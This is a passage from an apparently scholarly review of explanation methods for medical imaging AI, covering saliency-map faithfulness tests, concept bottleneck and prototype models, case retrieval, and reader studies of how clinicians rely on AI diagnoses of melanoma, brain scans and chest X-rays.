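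In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of heat maps that does not depend on whether they look right. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the heat maps again. The randomised network has lost what it learned, so its maps should look quite different. Chapagai and colleagues note that with some methods the maps barely changed. Such maps reflect the image much more than the network's training.

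In a study of chest X-rays, Arun and colleagues (2021) found that several heat-map methods failed tests of localisation, robustness or repeatability. Saporta and colleagues (2022) also studied chest X-rays and found that heat maps located abnormalities less accurately than radiologists' own markings did.

Localisation tests only whether a heat map is plausible. If a network detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain, a faithful map should miss the lung. Poor repeatability is also ambiguous. If researchers train the same design twice and the heat maps differ, the heat-map method may be unstable, or the two networks may have learned different cues. To test faithfulness properly, researchers need to know in advance which part of the image a network can use.

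### Brain scans with a known answer

In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) created such a test with MRI scans of 45,760 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They left the scans unaltered and chose prediction tasks whose answer lay in a known part of the brain.

One task was to estimate the volume of the hippocampus. The raw volume would not have worked as a test, because brain measurements are correlated. People with big heads tend to have a big hippocampus, and ageing shrinks many regions at once, so a network could estimate its volume from the size of the ventricles. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation shared by many other regions. They subtracted the part of each hippocampal volume that those patterns could predict, and trained the network to estimate the remainder.

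They then blanked out the hippocampus and trained a network on what was left. It explained 4% of the variation in the corrected volumes, compared with 72% for a network trained on the whole brain. For most of the other measurements the figure fell to zero, but for the brain stem it was 31%.

The researchers counted the target as found if the correct region was among the three that the map marked most strongly, out of about 100. They counted a false alarm if the map strongly marked anything more than 2 cm outside the target. The table shows how often each happened. The ranges for LRP cover four common sets of rules.

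| What the network estimated | Target found, Grad-CAM | Target found, SmoothGrad | False alarm, LRP | False alarm, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the pallidum | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Brightness of the putamen | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Volume of the caudate | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Thickness of the short insular gyrus | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
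| Thickness of the postcentral gyrus | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Area of the orbital gyrus | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Area of the gyrus rectus | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

Grad-CAM usually found the caudate but almost never found the hippocampus. This pattern fits erratic failure better than the consistent failure Siegel and colleagues describe. Using feature maps from an earlier, more detailed layer raised the figure for the hippocampus to 65% but lowered the one for the caudate to 8%. A researcher who did not already know the answer could not have told which layer to trust.

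SmoothGrad also did best on harder tasks. In one, the researchers invented two diseases, each defined by an unusual combination of two regions, such as a large gyrus rectus with a small caudate. In another, the network estimated the total volume of white matter lesions, whose positions vary from person to person. The results were similar when the researchers repeated the main tests with a different CNN design.

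Some of LRP's false alarms, the marks far from the hippocampus, may be regions that the network used for comparison. The corrected hippocampal volume describes how large the hippocampus is compared with what the rest of the brain would suggest, so a network may need to examine the rest of the brain to estimate it. Blanking out the hippocampus shows that the other regions are not enough by themselves, but it does not show that the network ignores them. The researchers acknowledge this possibility in their supplement and argue that a useful medical map should concentrate on the region directly related to the target. That preference is reasonable, but such a map may not faithfully show what the network used.

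This objection does not explain Grad-CAM's result. The network had to use the hippocampus to estimate it, yet Grad-CAM's strongest marks missed the hippocampus in 94% of cases.

### Why the ranking reversed on photographs

The same researchers ran the methods on 7,769 everyday photographs from ImageNet, using outlines of the objects as the correct answer. LRP and Grad-CAM now did well, and SmoothGrad did worse.

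Siegel and colleagues conclude that developers had tuned LRP and Grad-CAM to everyday photographs. Grad-CAM works on coarse late-layer maps, which suit a large object such as a dog better than a thin fold of brain. Researchers had chosen popular LRP rules partly because their maps trace the edges of objects clearly. In a brain scan the sharpest edges surround the fluid-filled ventricles and the brain stem, and these rules tended to mark those places whatever the network was estimating. LRP's basic rule, which is equivalent to input × gradient, did well on the brain scans, so the fault seems to lie in the later rules, not in the idea of sharing out the score.

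The photographs are a weaker test than the brain scans, because a network may recognise an object partly by its surroundings. For the network that associated dumbbells with arms, for example, a faithful map might mark the arm, and would lose points for that. SmoothGrad's lower score on photographs may therefore be partly due to the scoring.

The brain study covered only two types of structural MRI and no transformers, and most of its networks estimated anatomical measurements instead of diagnosing a disease. Its results are a good reason to prefer SmoothGrad for similar CNNs on similar scans, but they don't show that it is the best choice for moles or lung nodules.

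### What this means for earlier maps of Alzheimer's disease

Brain researchers have mostly used the methods that did badly. Siegel's group consulted two surveys of the field, which counted 32 uses of Grad-CAM or a closely related method, eight of LRP and one of SmoothGrad.

Böhle and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to a CNN that classifies MRI scans for Alzheimer's disease. Kerstin Ritter, a co-author, is also a senior author of the later study by Siegel and colleagues, which questions the method. Siegel and colleagues did not rerun the 2019 analysis, so they have not shown that its maps are wrong. They suggest that earlier findings of this kind may need to be re-evaluated, especially strong claims about exactly where the marks are.

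Such maps are unusually hard to judge in Alzheimer's disease. LRP tends to mark the edges of the ventricles even when the network is estimating something other than the disease, and a neurologist would find those marks convincing because Alzheimer's enlarges the ventricles. A mark on the hippocampus is better evidence, but when Siegel's networks did depend on the hippocampus, LRP also strongly marked distant regions in 41% to 72% of cases. A researcher who listed every marked region as one the network used would probably list too many.

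The choice of method can even reverse a conclusion. Siegel's group trained a network to estimate people's age from brain scans, then compared its heat maps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis with those for similar healthy people. The LRP and Grad-CAM maps showed the area around the ventricles doing more to raise the age estimates of the patients than those of the healthy people, while the SmoothGrad and input × gradient maps showed it doing less. A paper that used only one method would have reported whichever result it got as a finding about the network.

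The skull-stripping study is still informative despite its LRP maps, because its main result rests on altered scans.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heat maps can reveal a planted shortcut. Stefan Haufe worked on both this study and Siegel's. The question goes back to a well-known 2019 demonstration in which an LRP map highlighted a photographer's watermark on a picture of a horse. The watermark was more common in the horse pictures, and people took the map as proof that LRP had revealed the network's use of it as a shortcut.

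Clark's group trained CNNs to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. The networks trained on the first version used the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 when the watermark was again more common on dogs in the test pictures, and 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs.

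The researchers then made heat maps with five methods, including two versions of LRP. The maps gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance whichever data the network had learned from, including the data without watermarks. If the maps revealed shortcuts, they should have marked the watermark much more strongly for the networks that relied on it. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, compared with 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been a shortcut or merely common in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which has no access to the network, produced pictures similar to the heat maps.

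A watermark might disturb a network that had never seen one, in which case the map should mark it. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half of the test pictures had them. But a dermatologist wants to know whether the network treats a ruler as a sign of cancer, and she can't learn that from the map if it highlights a bright ruler either way.

The experiment did not include Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, and it used images of cats rather than skin lesions. But it suggests another reason why LRP does well on photographs. The object is often the most conspicuous thing in the picture, so a method that highlights conspicuous things will seem to work.

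Other methods do better in other tests. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, by altering parts of the scans and measuring the effect on the output. Among the methods that explain a particular diagnosis, Grad-CAM was one of the two strongest, although its rank depended on how the researchers set up the test. Developers therefore have to test a heat-map method on the network and the type of image that clinicians will use.

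Developers can also pool heat maps from many images and have a computer group similar ones, in the hope that a shortcut will appear as a separate cluster. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that this technique performed poorly when the features were complex or when few images lacked the shortcut. Medical data often have both problems.

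### Convincing maps of wrong answers

Clinicians have a more practical reason to want heat maps, which might help them notice when the network is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. They trained a CNN and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about 12 findings, including lung nodules and masses. Depending on the site and the network, 47% to 66% of the findings they flagged were false alarms according to the reference standard.

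The Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test. When the researchers replaced the weights in the CNN's final layer with random ones, the new maps had almost no correlation with the originals, so the originals did depend on what the network had learned. But the maps located abnormalities poorly. For 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the CNN's map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined in 57.5% of cases, compared with 38.1% for the transformer's map and 88.8% for points marked by other radiologists. The CNN's maps located an enlarged heart (96% at the NIH) much more accurately than thickening of the lung's lining (5% in Hanoi).

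The researchers then measured how far each map concentrated on the chest. If 80% of the heat lies in a chest area that fills half the image, the concentration is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and evenly spread heat gives 1. The typical value for the CNN was between 1.55 and 1.67, for false alarms as well as for correct findings. The table shows how well two measures separated the CNN's correct flags from its false alarms, as an AUC:

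| Site | Concentration of the heat map on the chest | How far the score exceeded the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The heat map was no better than guessing at two sites and worse than the network's own score at all three. Combining the heat map with that score, using a formula fitted at the NIH, never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi the combination did worse than a formula without the heat map. Maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with false alarms at the NIH, but more common with correct findings in Hanoi. Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, showed a similar change between hospitals for the CNN.

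This is probably because something in the lungs usually resembles pneumonia when a network wrongly reports it, so even a faithful map marks the lungs. Heat maps may reveal that a network relied on a hospital's text marker, but they are little help in detecting when it has misclassified a shadow.

Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, however. It would count a map that marks a rib or an old scar as a good result because both are inside the chest, while a radiologist might recognize what the map marks. The researchers did not test how radiologists use the maps.

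### What a faithful map leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only where the influential pixels are, not which of their properties mattered. Location is enough to detect some shortcuts. A ruler, a chest drain or a text marker occupies its own part of the image, so highlighting there would be a clear warning.

Many other cues appear in the same part of the image as the disease. The classifiers that DeGrave's group audited responded to the photograph's colour balance, which affects every pixel of the lesion. A faithful map could therefore mark the lesion, and a dermatologist would take this as a good sign. Sybil's scores vary with the software setting that controls image sharpness. If they vary because the setting makes a nodule's edge look rougher, the map will mark the nodule, just as it would if the nodule were really spiculated.

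A heat map may not distinguish one diagnosis from its opposite. Suppose the network in the Grad-CAM example also has a score for "ordinary mole", with weights of 0.4 and −0.1 on the same two feature maps. The weighted sum is [0.8, −0.3; 0.4, −0.1], and clipping leaves [0.8, 0; 0.4, 0]. Programs usually rescale a heat map so that its brightest cell has full colour. After rescaling, the map for "ordinary mole" is identical to the map for melanoma.

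The clinician has to infer which feature in the marked area the network responded to. If the map marks a patch of blue-white haze on the mole that scored 0.82, she will probably assume that the network treated the haze as a sign of melanoma, because she would. But it may have responded to glare from the dermatoscope in the same spot. To tell which, she would need an output that names the feature, or a second picture in which only the glare had changed.

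## Explanations by clinical features and similar cases

Some methods are meant to identify the feature that influenced a network, which a heat map cannot do. They use signs that clinicians already look for, such as a blue-white veil (a haze that suggests melanoma), an irregular border or a spiculated nodule. Other methods show the clinician earlier cases that resemble the current one.

A clinician can compare the named features or similar cases with the image, but she can detect the network's reliance on an irrelevant cue this way only if those features or cases determined its answer.

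### Testing a finished network for a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which let a developer test a trained network for any concept she can illustrate with pictures. To test for a veil, she collects a set of pictures that show one and a set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network and records the output of one layer, which is a list of numbers for each picture. A linear classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the pictures with a veil.

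The program next calculates how much the melanoma score s would change if the layer's output moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity to the concept = ∇s · v

Here ∇s is the list of gradients of the score with respect to the numbers in the layer. If the layer has only two numbers, with gradients of 0.3 and −0.1, and v is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. A shift towards "veil" would therefore raise the melanoma score. The program repeats this for every melanoma picture. The TCAV score is the share of these pictures with a positive sensitivity, so it is 0.7 if 70 out of 100 are positive.

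Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The researchers tested TCAV on networks whose cues they could check. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks with captions of varying reliability, and then removed the captions to see how much each network had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. The researchers also showed heat maps for two of the networks to 50 people, who identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the two heat-map methods was SmoothGrad, which did well on brain scans in the study by Siegel's group.

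A TCAV score describes a whole class of images, so it is more useful to a developer than to a dermatologist with one patient. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For mild cases, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. A developer could use this finding to correct the network.

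*MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) adapted the method to single skin lesions. Its CNN diagnosed one melanoma with 100% confidence. According to the concept scores, a large diameter strongly supported the diagnosis (+5.32), while asymmetry (−2.77), multiple colours (−0.74) and an irregular border (−0.33) counted against it. Dermatologists treat all four as signs of melanoma. In another example, a large diameter supported a diagnosis of an ordinary mole.

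The network may have learned something odd about size, especially since the system measures diameter in pixels, and a lesion fills more pixels when the camera is closer. Alternatively, the vectors may not represent the concepts they are named after. A dermatologist could not tell from the scores which of these is true. Ilyosbekov accepts that the explanations cannot guarantee that the network follows clinical logic.

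### Making the diagnosis depend on named features

In a concept bottleneck model, a CNN scores each clinical feature, or concept, and a second, usually much smaller model calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to convert an ordinary network into this kind of model by giving one of its layers one unit per concept and training each unit to match experts' labels.

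Suppose a bottleneck model for melanoma uses three features, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Its second stage calculates the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the lesion is a melanoma:

log-odds = −3 + 2a + 2.5b + c

For one mole, the CNN produces these scores:

| Feature | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network (a) | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
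| Blue-white veil (b) | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Irregular border (c) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Constant | | | −3.0 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The dermatologist can see that the veil contributed most, so she looks for it and finds only glare. She sets b to 0, which lowers the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 0.27.

A heat map would not have let her correct the mistake and obtain a new score. With the bottleneck model, she can do both once she sees that the model has scored a veil where there is none, even if she does not know that glare caused the error.

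Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on 36,369 knee X-rays. The models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Their typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 grades, compared with 0.44 for a standard network. The researchers then simulated corrections by replacing the CNN's feature scores with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten features reduced the error to about 0.3.

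This is close to a best case, because the corrections came from the reference labels and no radiologist used the model. A radiologist in a clinic would sometimes replace a correct score with a wrong one.

### Feature scores with hidden information

The second stage of a bottleneck model is transparent, but the first is still an opaque CNN, so a score labelled "irregular border" may reflect features other than the border.

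The risk depends partly on how developers train the two stages. They can train them separately, using experts' labels as the input to the second stage, or train both together to predict the features and the diagnosis. In joint training, the CNN can reduce its error by putting any useful information into the feature scores. Suppose the resulting model gives the border score a weight of 10, and ink beside a mole raises that score from 0.5 to 0.6, a difference too small for a dermatologist to judge by eye. The log-odds rise by 1, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73.

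Koh's group found signs of this problem. When they trained a joint model with little emphasis on the features, replacing its feature scores with the correct values made its grades slightly worse. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) goes further and reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. That conclusion depends on explanation methods applied after training, which can themselves misrepresent how a model works, but Koh's result does not depend on them.

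When the two stages are trained separately, the second cannot learn to use hidden information. In Koh's knee experiment, the separately trained model was slightly less accurate at first but the most accurate once the researchers had corrected all ten features.

A bottleneck can also make a network less dependent on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each of 200 bird species onto its own type of background for training, then changed the pairings for the test. The standard network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share a feature such as a black wing, so during training the feature appeared against several backgrounds and was only weakly associated with any one of them. Medical shortcuts may be harder to block. If a veil or ragged border prompts doctors to draw around a mole in ink, the ink will predict both those features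 and the diagnosis.

The list of features may also be incomplete, which can reduce accuracy. Developers sometimes let information from the image reach the second stage directly, which can recover the lost accuracy. But then setting b to 0 may not remove the influence of the supposed veil, because information about it may also reach the second stage directly. Radiologists have no established features to list for Sybil's most ambitious task, predicting cancers that nobody can see on the scan.

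### Examples from skin, brain and lung

Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, used asymmetry, border and colour, the first three criteria of the "ABCD" rule that dermatologists learn. Their program outlines the lesion, compares it with its mirror image to measure asymmetry, averages the curvature of its border, and calculates how much its hue, saturation and brightness vary.

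The researchers trained part of a vision transformer so that its description of each image would match these three measurements. The system had an accuracy of 92.8% and an AUC of 0.961, while a plain vision transformer reached 94.3% and 0.972 on the same public collection. The final classifier uses the transformer's description rather than the measurements themselves, so this is not a bottleneck model. A dermatologist who disagreed with the asymmetry score could not correct it and get a new diagnosis.

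For Alzheimer's disease, the obvious features are the volumes of brain regions, which programs such as NeuroQuant already report. The closest comparison with CNNs on the same data is by Wen's group, whose linear SVM scored within about a percentage point of the best CNN on the ADNI test set. But the SVM adds up contributions from single voxels, so the comparison does not test a model restricted to named regions. A neurologist would still have to group the contributions into regions before comparing the result with what she sees.

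Shen, Han and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a three-dimensional CNN to rate lung nodules on five features as well as malignancy. They compared it with the same network without the features, using the same divisions of the data:

| | With features | Without features |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for malignancy | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| Sensitivity | 70.5% | 66.8% |
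| Specificity | 88.9% | 88.9% |

The features did not reduce accuracy here, but the small gain is weak evidence that they help diagnose cancer. The dataset had no confirmed diagnoses, so the researchers used radiologists' suspicion of malignancy as the reference standard. The same radiologists had rated the features, and their impression of a nodule's margin or texture probably influenced how suspicious they found it.

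The network rated some features much better than others, with an AUC of 0.93 for calcification but only 0.57 for roundness, little better than guessing. The malignancy score also draws directly on the image, so it can be inconsistent with the features. The network correctly classified one nodule as benign despite getting four of its five features wrong, and classified another benign nodule as malignant despite getting all five right. In both cases, checking the features would have misled a radiologist about whether to trust the classification.

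### Who supplies the labels

Shen and colleagues left spiculation, one of the features radiologists most want to know about, out of their network because the dataset's annotators had labelled it inconsistently. They also left out lobulation (a scalloped edge). Zheng and colleagues omitted the "D" in the ABCD rule, which stands for differential structures inside the lesion, because they lacked detailed expert labels. These structures include the pigment network that dermatologists rely on in dermoscopy.

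Labelling takes a lot of work because an expert has to judge every feature in every training image. Koh and colleagues found that needing fewer images can partly offset this work, since one of their bottleneck models matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the knee X-rays. If a standard network needs 10,000 images with one label each, and a bottleneck model needs 2,500 images with ten feature labels and a diagnosis each, experts would supply 27,500 labels instead of 10,000, but from far fewer patients. The extra labelling may be worthwhile if each new image requires a biopsy, and a doctor who is already examining an image can add labels with fairly little extra work.

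Some newer methods use language models to generate the list of concepts, as *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Experts then don't have to write the list, but someone still has to check that the network's scores match what a dermatologist would see.

Experts also disagree, which affects the model's training and use. In the melanoma example, a dermatologist who sees a definite veil would set b to 1 and get a probability of 0.82, while a colleague who sees only glare would get 0.27. The model is useful for making this disagreement explicit, but it cannot determine which dermatologist is right.

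### Prototypes and similar cases

A prototype network can be trained using only the class of each image, without labels for individual features, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) do in *This Looks Like That*. The CNN divides an image into a grid, typically 7×7, and describes each cell with a list of numbers. The network also learns a set of prototypes for each class, each of which is a similar list. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the description of the nearest patch from a training image of that class, so users can look at the patch.

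To classify a new image, the network compares every prototype with every cell and keeps each prototype's best match. It multiplies these similarity scores by learned weights, adds them up for each class and applies softmax. Suppose a mole has similarities of 2.0 and 0.5 to two melanoma prototypes, and 0.6 and 0.4 to two prototypes of ordinary moles. If all the weights are 1, the class scores are 2.5 and 1.0, and the probability of melanoma is 82%. The dermatologist can see that most of the melanoma score came from one patch that resembles part of a known melanoma.

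*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a network that identifies a sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a clay-coloured sparrow. Birdwatchers have names for those parts, but one patch of a mole may resemble another in colour, texture or sharpness, and the network does not show which it used. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a second method to explain the prototypes. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), the match appears on the image as an enlarged heat map, so it is no more precise than the 7×7 grid. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds that the prototypes of one class are often repetitive, so several apparent reasons may be the same reason.

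Retrieval shows whole images instead of patches. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) recorded the 2,048 numbers that an ordinary CNN trained on skin lesions calculates just before its final layer. They compared images by the cosine similarity of these lists, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The program finds the most similar images with known diagnoses and counts how many have each diagnosis. If four of the five nearest are melanomas, it gives a melanoma probability of 0.8.

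The table compares this count, based on 16 images, with the network's usual output. The figures are AUCs for skin cancer:

| Images in the dataset | 16 similar cases | Usual output |
|---|---|---|
| 888 | 0.842 | 0.830 |
| 2,750 | 0.806 | 0.810 |
| 16,691 | 0.852 | 0.847 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The AUC on the largest dataset fell to 0.791 with only two similar images, so a dermatologist would have to look at more than two to get the full benefit.

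Retrieval can also suggest diagnoses that the network never learned, because a developer can add new cases to the library without retraining. When Tschandl and colleagues tested networks on eight diagnoses, only three of which had been in the training data, retrieval scored about twice as high as the usual output on a measure of precision. The usual output could not include the other five diagnoses, so the comparison favoured retrieval. MetaOptima, which funded the study and employed two of its authors, sells a retrieval tool.

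Similar cases could expose some shortcuts. If 12 of the 16 pictures contain ink and so does the new one, the dermatologist has reason to suspect that the network matched them by ink. She might not notice a match based on colour balance. The cases explain a diagnosis only if the system reaches it by counting them. If the system uses its normal output and displays similar pictures beside it, the pictures only illustrate the diagnosis, and their own diagnoses can differ from it.

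### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones after training. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, she reasons, it could replace the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, users cannot tell whether their case is among the 10% where the explanation is wrong.

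She also points out that doctors and judges have to combine a score with other information. ADAE, the open-source melanoma system, gives some of its networks the patient's age, so a dermatologist cannot tell how much its score already reflects age. With the three-feature model, the dermatologist can see that age plays no part.

The main objection to Rudin is that opaque models may be more accurate, but she calls the belief in a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her best examples come from tables of data with meaningful variables. A model with three simple rules, based on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the model helped researchers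 find mistakes in the data and make larger improvements.

Images are harder, because pixels are not meaningful features and someone has to extract the features first. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision but thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The evidence is mixed:

| Study | Measure | Interpretable version | Standard network | Does the answer depend only on the features or cases shown? |
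|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, knees | Error in grade | 0.42–0.44 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Koh and colleagues, birds | Misclassified | 20–24% | 17.5% | Yes |
| Tschandl and colleagues, largest dataset | AUC | 0.852 | 0.847 | Yes, if the system counts the cases |
| Shen and colleagues, nodules | AUC | 0.856 | 0.847 | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, melanoma | AUC | 0.961 | 0.972 | No |

The knee result supports Rudin, but doctors define the grade of arthritis by the same features that are in the bottleneck, and lung cancer has no such definition. For nodules matched for size, the opaque Radboud network was much more accurate than the PanCan formula. This does not refute Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is unnecessary, because a better interpretable model might close the gap, but hospitals have to choose among existing models.

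Her argument about faithfulness is also too strong when applied to single cases. If covering a ruler in the image sharply lowers a mole's score, that tells us something true and useful about the network, even though it could not replace the network. The argument works better against methods that claim to describe a model's reasoning as a whole.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, defends a more conditional version of Rudin's position. He thinks opacity matters in medicine to the extent that it keeps a model from working on new patients or clinicians from using it well. He compares three responses, which are explaining opaque models, relying on evidence of their reliability, and making models interpretable by design, and judges the last the most promising. On this view, even a readable bottleneck model must be shown to work at new hospitals and when clinicians use it.

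### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can turn a diagnosis into a fluent report. Zheng's system sorts its measurements of asymmetry, border and colour into five levels of severity. CLIP, a program that matches images with text, picks phrases that fit the picture, such as "asymmetric shape" or "blue-gray areas". The system passes all of this to the language model DeepSeek, which writes the report.

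The report may describe the lesion well, and a dermatologist can check each statement. But it does not give the cause of the diagnosis, because the classifier does not use the severity levels or the phrases to reach it. If someone changed the asymmetry level from high to low, the report would change but the diagnosis would stay the same. If the classifier had responded to a ruler in the image, the report would probably still discuss asymmetry and colour, because the language model receives descriptions of melanoma rather than a record of the classifier's calculation. The report is still partly related to the diagnosis, because training encouraged the classifier's features to agree with the measurements.

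Three dermatologists gave the system an average of 4.6 out of 5 for interpretability. Such ratings measure how plausible and clear a report is but cannot measure whether it is faithful, because the dermatologists had no way of knowing what the classifier had used.

The system in *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck and then draws a simple sketch of the features. For skin lesions, the sketches helped lay people. The paper is unusually direct in describing the sketching as a rationalisation that goes beyond the original prediction model.

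Researchers can test whether a written explanation is faithful to the model by changing the feature it cites. If a report attributes a diagnosis to a blue-white veil, they can edit the veil out of the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. With a bottleneck model, they can instead change the one number that represents the veil. The model's recalculated output then supports a sentence such as "without the veil, the probability would be 0.27", which a fixed template could produce as reliably as a language model could.

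## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Even a faithful explanation prevents an error only if the clinician notices the problem and overrides the network. The fifth premise of the argument for interpretable outputs is that she will. Researchers test this premise in reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose cases with either the system's answer alone or the answer and an explanation.

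### Four outcomes

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Any case can end in one of four ways:

| | Clinician follows the system | Clinician overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Correct diagnosis | Under-reliance: she discards a correct answer |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance: the error goes through | She catches the error |

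An explanation can make clinicians follow the system more often whether it is right or wrong. Suppose dermatologists classify 100 lesions as melanomas or ordinary moles, with help from a network that is right about 80 of them:

| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers followed, of 80 | 64 | 70 |
| Errors followed, of 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Errors caught, of 20 | 8 | 6 |
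| Agreement with the network | 76% | 84% |
| Correct diagnoses | 72% | 76% |

When the dermatologists see the explanation, they agree with the network more and make more correct diagnoses, but they catch fewer of its errors. Because the network is more accurate than they are, almost anything that makes them agree with it more will improve their accuracy on average.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct AI advice, as the paper acknowledges, so its result cannot show whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

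### Melanoma explained in dermatologists' terms

Tschandl and colleagues (2020) studied clinicians diagnosing skin lesions with AI support. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* reports that clinicians with good support were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone, and *Man, Machine, or Both?* adds that less experienced clinicians gained the most. But when the researchers deliberately supplied wrong advice, it misled clinicians, including experts. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that the participants also mostly ignored the explanations.

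Chanda and colleagues set out to build explanations that dermatologists would use. They gave 14 dermatologists 3,611 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles, with the biopsy diagnoses. The dermatologists used a fixed list to select the features that supported each diagnosis, then outlined them on the image. Melanoma features included grey patterns and thick, branching lines, while a single pattern in a single colour indicated an ordinary mole.

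The researchers then used these labels to train a concept bottleneck model, which diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of its features. During training, the loss also increased if the Grad-CAM map for a feature did not overlap the area the dermatologists had outlined. The model's balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for a standard network of the same design.

The explanation names each feature and outlines the area that most influenced its score. It calls the evidence strong if the calibrated score is above 0.7 and weaker otherwise. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that coloured heat maps hid the lesion.

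In all, 116 clinicians completed the study, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each judged 15 images, one of which was a repeat, and half of the 14 different lesions were melanomas. Most worked without AI in the first phase, and all saw the system's diagnosis in the second and the explanation as well in the third. The lesions stayed the same, with at least two weeks between phases. The average ratings for confidence and trust below combine figures that the paper gives separately for certain and uncertain predictions:

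| | No AI | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, out of 10 | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis, out of 10 | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Seeing the system's diagnosis made the clinicians more accurate. The explanations added less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose for 52 clinicians, fell for 34 and did not change for 30.

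Confidence and trust rose significantly. Chanda and colleagues report increases of about 12% and 18%, but the average ratings rose by only about a quarter of a point. The researchers seem to have averaged the percentage change for each image, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as 100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%.

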